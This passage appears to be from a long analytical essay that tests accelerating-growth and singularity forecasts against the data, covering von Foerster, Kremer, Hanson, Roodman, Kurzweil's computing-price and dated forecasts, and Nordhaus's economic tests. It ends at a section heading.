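It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant the date, which was his 115th birthday. A fit with a margin of 5.5 years can't single out a day, and he had also trained as a magician. MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that humanity was originally going to "choke" to death, until the authors changed the wording to the funnier "be squeezed". He also found that von Foerster alone wrote the replies to the critics. When *Science* sent von Foerster one letter, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke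 and had to rewrite his reply.

Von Foerster seems to have been serious about birth control. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" ends by recommending that the world halve its birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, so the forecast was never literally wrong. This is a weak defence, because the paper also gives a reason why growth should accelerate, and that reason can be tested without the condition.

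### What an observer could have known in 1975

In 1975 the world had about 4.1 billion people, half a billion more than the formula predicted. Average growth since 1960 had been faster than the curve required, and for fifteen years the curve had been more accurate than professional forecasts. On all these measures, the doomsday forecast would have looked successful in 1975, and if anything too conservative.

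Yearly growth rates are the evidence against the forecast. They fell from 2.3% to a little under 2% in twelve years, whereas on the curve they should have risen by about a quarter. A careful observer would have taken this seriously but had good reasons to hesitate. Many countries count their people only once in ten years, so recent growth rates were partly guesswork, and the dip might have been temporary. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody knew at the time that growth was peaking.

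Knowing the cause would have helped more than a few extra years of data. Someone who knew that falling death rates had driven the acceleration, and that birth rates were now falling too, could have concluded in 1975 that the curve would no longer hold. Without that knowledge, an observer would probably have had to wait until the late 1980s. When population reached 5 billion in 1987, it was still 7% above the curve, but growth had averaged only 1.7% a year since 1974, and the curve now required 2.5% and rising. Growth rates had by then been departing from the curve for two decades.

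### What the failure refutes

The cleanest test of the 1960 hypothesis is to compare actual population growth with the rate predicted for a population of that size, regardless of the date. Under von Foerster's equation, a population of 8 billion should grow by about 4.3% a year. Between 2022 and 2026 it grew by about 0.9% a year. The equation also predicts that the growth rate rises with population, but the rate has fallen since 1960 while population has risen by more than 150%. The UN now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

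It is much less clear that the failure counts against accelerating technology. In the feedback loop, more people have more ideas, better technology keeps more people alive, and the population grows. The economist Michael Kremer later built a formal model of this loop. Only the last step failed. Technology went on improving and people lived longer, but they chose to have fewer children. The population figures don't show that a given number of people became worse at inventing things. Ediev thinks the good historical fit may reflect a real feedback of this kind, even though it could not sustain the acceleration indefinitely.

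The blogger Alexander (2019) builds on this idea in his essay *1960*. He argues that technological growth depended on a growing supply of potential researchers, so slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity that the old trend implied. AI might bring it back by letting money buy more researchers without a larger population. If he is right, the population record is nearly irrelevant to I. J. Good's conditional claim, because machines would supply the researchers that population growth no longer does.

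Others have applied the hyperbola to quantities other than population. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cyberneticist Heylighen applied it to innovation and got a singularity around 2040. That may be reasonable, since the growth of ideas isn't limited by the pace of human reproduction. But the 24 population estimates don't measure innovation, so the hyperbola's fit to them shouldn't count in favour of the new version, which needs its own data.

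Birchenall thinks the mathematics was fine, and that the mistake was to treat the demographic conditions of one period as a permanent law. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He also mocks the fear of depopulation by applying Japan's current rate of population decline to the whole world until nobody is left. He extends the warning to AI, where he thinks present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

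He is right that a curve that fits past data well may not continue to fit, and this weakens any version of the singularity hypothesis based mainly on extending a curve. It is weaker evidence against a version that specifies a mechanism. Demographers could explain that population growth would stop because parents would want fewer children once most children survived. A sceptic about AI needs an equally specific reason to expect the feedback to weaken, such as new ideas becoming harder to find, and that has to be measured separately.

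## Fitting accelerating curves to the history of world output

Total output is harder to dismiss than population. Population growth has more than halved since the 1960s, but people also became richer, and the world economy still doubled between 2000 and 2019. Researchers who fit curves to the long record disagree about whether growth has been accelerating for thousands of years or has only jumped once or twice, and about whether it will accelerate again.

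### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's model turns the feedback between people and ideas into equations. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast:

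growth rate of technology = g × P

Here P is population and g is research productivity per person. Kremer then assumes, like Thomas Malthus, that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence. The extra people share the same land, so income falls back, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. The population growth rate is therefore also proportional to P, so population follows the r = 2 hyperbola.

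Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. If technology had improved independently of population, larger populations would not have grown faster. He found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.03), and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

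The table uses Kremer's population figures. The last column is the population at the start of each period multiplied by his slope. Using the starting population somewhat understates the prediction when population rose a lot during the period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.058% | 0.003% |
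| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1600 | 265 to 545 | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| 1800–1960 | 900 to 3,019 | 0.76% | 0.47% |
| 1960–1980 | 3,019 to 4,450 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 to 5,333 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits the data well from 1000 to 1800 CE but poorly in antiquity. Population never exceeded 50 million between 5000 and 1000 BCE, so the line predicts growth below 0.03% a year, but actual growth averaged about twice that. This error has little effect on the regression because a few hundredths of a percentage point is tiny compared with modern growth rates.

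Kremer argues that population growth began accelerating long before industry, since it averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. This comparison depends heavily on its starting date. From 5000 BCE to the year 1, growth averaged 0.071%, nearly the same as in the following 1,600 years. His figures therefore show ups and downs but hardly any overall acceleration for most of the farming era, even though population rose from 5 million to 545 million between 5000 BCE and 1600.

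In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow. Incomes then rise and bring on the demographic transition, so Kremer did not expect population to become infinite.

He also considered whether technology could have accelerated its own growth without any contribution from population. To match the historical pattern, each doubling of technology would have had to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

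### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more people should have advanced faster.

By 1500, the technology of the four inhabited regions followed the order of their land areas. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, and finally Tasmania. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone needles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island is smaller still, with about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last people died out some 4,000 years after the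 sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that technology would match the order of land area by chance once in 24 times for the four regions, and once in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

He also used the model to predict how densely people lived in 1500, after choosing its constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
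| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

This is probably the best evidence that the number of people mattered, because it doesn't rely on fitting a curve through time. But it covers only five regions, and a bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. For the Americas, the model predicts about a sixth of the actual density. Matching the Old World requires a constant about six times as large as the slope in Kremer's regression, so the two tests support the same idea with very different numbers.

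### A few eras of steady growth

The economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into separate eras. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he proposed that the economy grows at a roughly constant rate for a very long time, until a much faster kind of growth takes over. In the May 2000 revision, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Actual growth was slower than the industry figure because, on his estimate, the change from farming to industry was still under way.

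Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for his model of successive growth eras, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. The comparison favors his model a little, because it has eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has three. But steady growth with a doubling time of about 900 years matches the long flat stretch in Kremer's figures.

If world output follows a hyperbola, its growth rate should climb visibly for decades before growth becomes explosive. On Hanson's reading, steady growth is normal between transitions, so two centuries of it are little evidence of whether another jump is coming.

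Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones, including the change from the slow evolution of bigger brains to the spread of human hunters. That gave a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These figures are close to each other, but they come from only three transitions, and his forecasts changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had expected growth to reach a doubling time between one month and four years, probably within about 50 years. By the end of 2000, he expected a doubling time of days (Hanson, 2000). The same method gave 1976 and 1996 as dates for the next transition, but no transition happened in either year.

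Hanson's more useful suggestion is to look for the next era of growth within the current one, because a faster kind of growth may exist on a small scale long before it affects total world output. For example, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

Suppose that a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is still below 4% after three years, but it reaches about 12% after seven and passes 20% in the ninth. National accounts would give little warning, but anyone who measured the new sector separately could see the change coming for most of a decade. But most fast-growing sectors slow down as they approach the size of the rest of the economy, so rapid growth in a small sector can't show that it will transform the whole economy.

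### Random shocks in a process that feeds on itself

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were real breaks or just noise around one accelerating trend. Answering this requires a model of the noise, and his paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) argues that earlier work treated the noise wrongly.

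The usual method fits a smooth curve and treats each departure from it as a separate error. But when growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock has lasting effects. A plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly and, a century later, is even further below the size it would have reached. Kremer's regression accounts for this better because it predicts each period's growth from the population at the start of that period, but it still leaves out how shocks within a period build on one another.

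Roodman borrowed a method from finance, where economists use it to model share prices. It adds a small random shock at every instant:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the output that people reinvest in further growth. The second, with δ negative, is the gradual loss of what they have built up. The last term is the random shock, dW, whose typical size depends on σ and the size of the economy. Without the losses and shocks, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + B, so any B above 0 gives a hyperbola.

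Roodman puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, and a disaster that destroyed a tenth of output a thousand years before the singularity would postpone it by about 60 years.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but his model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability depends on the equation being right, and the equation contains no limit to growth. The range of dates also leaves out any doubt about whether the equation is right.

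Roodman then tested his model at fourteen dates. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of possible futures, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur among the fourteen dates only about 1% of the time. The results since 1960 are at low percentiles because growth has not accelerated as much as the earlier record implied. The model therefore fits the long-run record well, but it does not predict the Industrial Revolution or the slower growth after the 1960s.

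The projected date has also moved later as data have been added. With data up to 2000, Roodman's method gives a median date of 2031, which was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it gives 2047, which was 28 years away, so the projected singularity was only three years closer after nineteen years. When he used a different series for ancient incomes, with data up to 2000, the median date was 2022.

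A copy of the paper posted in May 2026 has the same text and data as in 2020, so the 2047 date doesn't account for the pandemic or recent AI. Leaving out shocks, the curve implies annual growth of nearly 7% in 2019 and about 9% in 2026, passing Nordhaus's 20% in about 2037. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019 and is still far below 9%. The economy could in principle catch up with the curve, but each year of ordinary growth makes 2047 less plausible.

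### How much of the record is guesswork

Also in 2020, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the ancient figures are largely guesses, and that a single industrial take-off explains the record about as well as thousands of years of acceleration. He thinks growth before industry may have been irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling. He also pointed to radiocarbon evidence that farming sped up growth separately in different regions, which fits poorly with one smooth curve for the whole world.

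Population estimates from different researchers rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that the researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. He also found what seems to be an arithmetical error. Hanson's series uses an estimate of half a million people for 750,000 BCE, but multiplying the land area and population density behind that estimate gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the scientist who had published the estimate, the scientist readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

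Incomes are even less certain. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Between those dates, Roodman assumes income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

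DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, estimated ancient incomes from population growth, based on how the two moved together in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. DeLong's estimates show income rising between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's show it falling. Any feedback between population and output found in such series will partly reflect the assumptions used to build them.

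Roodman tested how much errors in the older figures matter by raising them all, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the earliest, and then lowering them by the same factors. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a general over- or underestimate would change the date little, but it does less to address Garfinkel's worry. He doubts the pattern of growth between the old figures, and shifting them all in the same direction preserves much of that pattern.

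In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman asked whether the hyperbolic hypothesis, as usually stated, can be refuted. Garfinkel's version was that growth had "tended to be roughly proportional" to output until the twentieth century. Roodman said nobody can calculate how improbable the data would be if this were true without knowing how large the departures from proportionality should be and how they should behave. Any curve fits if the error term can absorb the difference. An explicit model at least requires the errors to look random, so a long run of errors in one direction counts against it.

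He also thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. A growth rate exactly proportional to output means B = 1, but any B above zero leads to a singularity. The mathematics is right, though it defends the hypothesis by weakening it, and a small B is hard to distinguish from zero when the ancient data are this poor.

However, Roodman's own test is evidence against the smooth curve, and he conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He added that episodes don't rule out a singularity. If growth in each era is a hundred times faster than in the last, and each era multiplies output by only a few hundred, infinitely many eras fit into a finite time.

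Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the years before 1600. Growth was certainly much faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, but there is little evidence that the growth rate was already rising steadily in that earlier period.

### Could AI workers restart the acceleration?

Defenders of the long-run pattern can argue that falling birth rates broke it and that AI could restore it. Alexander made this argument about research, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) applies it to the whole economy. For most of history, people turned extra output into more workers, tools and ideas. Smaller families broke the link from output to workers, but companies could restore it by building AI systems that do people's work.

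Roodman uses a simple example to show how reinvestment can accelerate growth. Suppose an economy produces 1 unit of output and reinvests enough to double its workers, skills, machines and technology. Twice the inputs, used twice as well, produce 4 units. The economy can now reinvest four times as much, which triples every input, so output rises ninefold to 36. If the number of workers or the level of technology grows at a fixed rate that output can't affect, this acceleration need not happen. Standard growth models assume such fixed rates, which is why they predict steady growth.

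The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one parameter can reverse these models' predictions. If AI replaces all human labour, output depends only on capital, including the AI systems themselves, raised to some power α. If α is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually slows, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity.

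This is a strong objection to forecasts of infinite output, but a weaker one to forecasts of temporary explosive growth. With α at 0.9, for example, capital has to grow about a thousandfold before output per unit of capital halves. An economy that began to grow by 30% a year could therefore expand enormously before diminishing returns slowed it much.

The bigger problem is that falling birth rates can't be the whole explanation. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, which has more than doubled since 1960 even though it now rises more slowly. Technology should therefore be improving more than twice as fast as it did then, but it isn't. New ideas must also have become harder to find, and a later test measures how much harder.

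Kremer allows for this in a more general version, following the economist Charles Jones. In that version, the growth rate of technology settles at a level proportional to the growth rate of population, whatever the population's size. Kremer's illustrative values are 1% for population growth and 2% for technological growth. Under this model, smaller families slow technological progress, and a growing population of AI workers would speed it up. But Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. This doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it either, because the United States uses ideas from the whole world.

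Both sides expect ordinary growth as long as people do most of the work, so a few more years of data on total output won't settle the dispute. They could be told apart by how technology responds once AI makes the effective workforce, meaning people plus the AI systems that can replace them, grow much faster than the population.

Kremer's values give a rough idea of how long that would take. If the effective workforce started growing by 5% a year, technological growth would eventually rise from 2% to 10%, but it would take about 16 years to reach 4%. If the workforce grew by 30% a year, technological growth would reach 4% in about two years. If the number of AI workers grew that fast for a decade and technology kept improving at its old pace, the falling birth rate could no longer credibly explain the slowdown.

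Faster growth would support Davidson's explanation, though it could still be a single jump of the kind Hanson describes. Roodman's curve gives a stricter prediction, that each doubling of world output takes about a third less time than the one before. In a 2001 paper that Roodman quotes, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette wrote that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". The transition need not be towards more growth. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing.

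## Computing power and Kurzweil's dated forecasts

The price of computing has halved more times in thirty years than world output has doubled in twelve thousand, so a change in the rate of progress should be much easier to see in computing than in the economy. Kurzweil's version of the singularity hypothesis rests largely on this price record. His other main evidence is a series of milestones in evolution and technology that get closer together towards the present.

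### Where the acceleration comes from

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would form a straight line on his logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

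He explained the curve with a simple model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

If spending is constant in Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This is the growth equation with r = 1, so using better computers to design better computers gives ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only because Kurzweil assumes that spending grows exponentially too. It would stop rising if spending levelled off, and spending on computers can't grow faster than the whole economy for ever.

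If spending rose in proportion to V instead, r would be 2 and the curve would be hyperbolic. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) note that some equations in Kurzweil's 2005 book allow a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejected those solutions in favour of doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, so his theory doesn't require anything to become infinite.

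The formula he fitted to his data is

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 months |

The acceleration is slow, because the growth rate takes 57 years to double. Compared with steady growth at the formula's rate for 2000, Kurzweil's curve is only 44% higher by 2010, a gap that is easy to miss among machines of different designs. By 2026 it is 14 times higher. Testing for the acceleration therefore required about twenty years, which have now passed.

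### Prices since 2000

The longest price series is in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), where Nordhaus writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. That figure is probably the yearly rise in computing per dollar. A 53% yearly fall would have cut the cost by 24 powers of ten, but the whole axis of his chart covers only 16. If computing per dollar rose by 53% a year, it doubled every 20 months, and the cost of a computation fell by about 35% a year.

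Kurzweil's formula gives an average of 57% a year for the same period, so the two figures nearly agree. But a long average can't show whether the rate was rising, so we need to look at the later years. Nordhaus saw a possible slowdown in chip speeds in those years, but thought that parallel computing and better software had made up for it in many uses. The fastest supercomputers improved by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, though their speed depends on their owners' spending as well as on the price of computing.

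More recent estimates put the doubling time of computing per dollar at over two years, according to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. In the ten years to 2026, computing per dollar would rise about 1,700-fold under Kurzweil's formula, but at most 32-fold if each doubling takes two years or more.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision. At that price, $1,000 bought about 1/390 of the computing power he forecast. At the low precision that many AI programs use, the card is rated some 16 times faster, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of 24. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the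 forecast would come true about nine years late by this low-precision measure. Kurzweil was closer on supercomputers, which he expected to match the brain by 2010. Nordhaus's figures imply that they did so in about 2013.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* defends the accelerating curve by arguing that recent estimates cover only one technology, the graphics chip, which is following its own S-curve, and that a new technology would then restore the long-run trend. This is possible, but Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Nothing has replaced the silicon chip so far, and a successor would now have to make up for the growth already missed as well as restore the old rate. Unless defenders of the curve say when the successor must arrive, no slowdown could count as evidence against it.

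### One jump or continuing acceleration

Kurzweil was probably right that the rate rose during the twentieth century. Nagy and his co-authors studied six measures of information technology, covering storage, bandwidth, speed of calculation and their costs. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-setting machines and allowed for correlation between errors in nearby years.

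Their model is equivalent to the growth equation with r as a free parameter. In all six series, the best estimate of r was above 1 by a statistically significant amount, so they could reject steady exponential growth.

Nagy and colleagues then compared three faster curves: a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and an exponential that switches once to a higher rate. Their scoring rule penalised curves with more adjustable constants. The single switch scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. They considered these differences too small to pick the best curve. The curves nearly coincide over the historical record and diverge widely afterwards. The singularity dates implied by the hyperbolas were also too uncertain to be useful.

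These results don't support Kurzweil's law over a single jump, which Nordhaus had earlier found in computing around the Second World War. Nagy and his co-authors doubted that a single jump would forecast well, because if there has been one, there could be others. However, their data came from a collection published in 2006, and the slower price declines since then fit one early jump much better than a rate that keeps rising.

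*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a series of studies in which individual technologies, not just computing, improve at a constant yearly rate over the long term.

### Milestones and memory

Kurzweil's milestones go back to the first cells. Major steps took billions of years at first, tens of millions during the Cambrian explosion, a century or two by the year 1000, and a few years by 2001. But the bias towards recent events, which Sandberg warns about, can by itself shrink the gaps between milestones.

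Suppose one important event has happened every ten years for the past 10,000 years. A writer lists every event from the last century, one in ten from the 900 years before it, and one in a hundred from earlier years.

| Time before the present | Events that happened | Events on the list | Gap between listed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 years | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 90 | 9 | 100 years |
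| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 900 | 9 | 1,000 years |

The gaps on the list shrink a hundredfold, although the pace of events never changed. Combining lists by different writers wouldn't remove the bias if they all live at about the same time. Comparing lists from different centuries might help to tell the bias from a real acceleration. If the bias is the whole explanation, the gaps on a list written in 1500 should shrink towards 1500. If events are really accelerating towards 2045, the gaps should shrink towards that date whoever made the list.

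Bias surely doesn't explain everything, since inventions like the steam engine really are recent. But Kurzweil claims more precisely that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and progress in 2026 should be about six times as fast as in 2000. Nobody can check these figures, because "progress" in this sense has no unit.

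### S-curves

Theodore Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to historical turning points, thinks Kurzweil mistakes the early part of such a curve for endless acceleration. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-range technology forecasting, cites papers Modis published on the subject over a decade, including "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

The usual S-curve, the logistic curve, starts out growing exponentially, but its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the curve is still only 10% below a pure exponential after growing a hundredfold. An observer at that point would find it very hard to tell the two curves apart or to estimate the ceiling.

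Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects new curves to keep starting. If each curve is ten times higher than the last and they arrive at regular intervals, total growth is roughly exponential. If the intervals shrink, growth is faster than exponential. The S-shape of individual technologies therefore can't settle whether overall growth will level off. Modis would have to show that the whole series has a ceiling, and Kurzweil would have to show that new technologies will arrive on time. The 2020 study of improvement rates supports Kurzweil on the question of a ceiling, since it finds that S-curves fit short stretches of a technology's history but not its long-run history.

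Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves to the running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves grow fastest in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They expect the current wave to fade by 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A separate count of AI papers also gave a peak in late 2024.

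The model explains 99.96% of the variation, but such a close fit is unsurprising because running totals are smooth and the model has ten adjustable constants. A rival formula in which growth speeds up towards a critical date did almost as well on a score that penalises extra constants (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better), though its average percentage error was larger. The data also end before the predicted peak, so the ceiling has to be estimated from the rising part of the curve, where it is hardest to estimate.

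The peak is too recent to check. On the fitted curve, the number of new systems per year would be only about 5% below its maximum by the middle of 2026, about 30% below by 2030 and about 70% below by 2035. A fair test therefore needs at least several more years of counts. Progress on measures of what AI models can do, the subject of a later test, has not slowed since 2024, but a curve fitted to the number of systems doesn't forecast how good they are.

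One of the model's dates already looks wrong. Jin and colleagues estimated that the number of papers on computers and language grew fastest in early 2022, but ChatGPT came out that November and set off a boom in this research.

### How accurate were the forecasts for 2009 and 2019?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 out of 147 in another.

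Some of this gap comes from how people divide the text into forecasts. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives credit for predicting that nothing would change. Kurzweil might also count several linked failures as one. But differences in counting can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 42% and 94%, and he clearly graded himself too generously.

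The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the ratings as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The forecasts were particularly weak on virtual reality, where Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room.

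A score of 24% is hard to judge because nobody had other forecasters answer the same questions in 1999. The statements also aren't independent, since many depend on the same assumptions about computers. Even a high score for 2009 would have been weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Over ten years, Kurzweil's curve differs so little from steady exponential growth that a forecaster who expected no acceleration could have made most of the same predictions.

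The direction of Kurzweil's errors is more informative. If progress were as fast as he thinks and he only misjudged the details, some developments should have come earlier than he said. Most of his misses seem to be things that hadn't happened yet. Some readers think his forecasts for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If his forecasts are always ten years early, his 2045 date for the singularity becomes 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999, it becomes 2091.

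### What 2029 and 2045 commit him to

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two remaining forecasts. He predicts that by 2029 AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

The 2029 forecast is strict because Kurzweil's 2001 essay included music, movement through the physical world and responses to emotion in human-level ability. An AI system that outperformed every mathematician wouldn't be enough. If the forecast succeeds, he will deserve a lot of credit for naming the date so early. Its success would be weaker evidence for his law, because the computing power that $1,000 buys didn't reach his estimate of the brain's on schedule. He also expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain, with the help of robots the size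 of blood cells by about 2030. AI companies have instead trained very large models on text and other data, at enormous expense.

The 2045 forecast requires much faster growth. If we count the billionfold increase from human-level machines in 2029, intelligence has to double about every six and a half months for 16 years. Under Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar rises about two-million-fold over those years, so more spending and better software would have to provide a further 500-fold increase. If computing per dollar continues to double only every two years, it will rise 256-fold, and spending and software will have to provide a further increase of about four-million-fold. By 2035, we should therefore be able to tell from the price of computing whether the 2045 forecast can still come true in the way he describes.

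## Nordhaus's tests of the economy

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. Even if computing were free and unlimited, people would still need food, and companies would still need workers, energy and materials. Nordhaus worked out the other conditions needed for better computers to cause explosive growth, then turned them into tests that anyone can repeat with official statistics. He first circulated the tests in 2015, revised them in January 2017 and published them in 2021. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

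### When cheap computing speeds up growth

The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when prices change. Suppose that information capital, such as computers and software, becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more of it relative to labour, so its share of their spending grows. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 0.8% more of it, and its share shrinks however much it improves.

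The share matters because it determines how much the improvement adds to growth:

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

K is the quantity of capital, A is its quality, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 as capital improves. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital that produces more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady. If it is below 1, α falls towards zero, labour limits growth, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

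Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more on the goods that improve fastest, although total consumption still couldn't grow faster than the output of the fastest-improving industry. Nordhaus checked up to 89 categories of American spending from 1929 onwards and found that people tended to spend a growing share on whatever became relatively more expensive. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the pattern comes mostly from 1948 to 1969, and there is no significant pattern in either direction after that.

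### How long the mechanism takes

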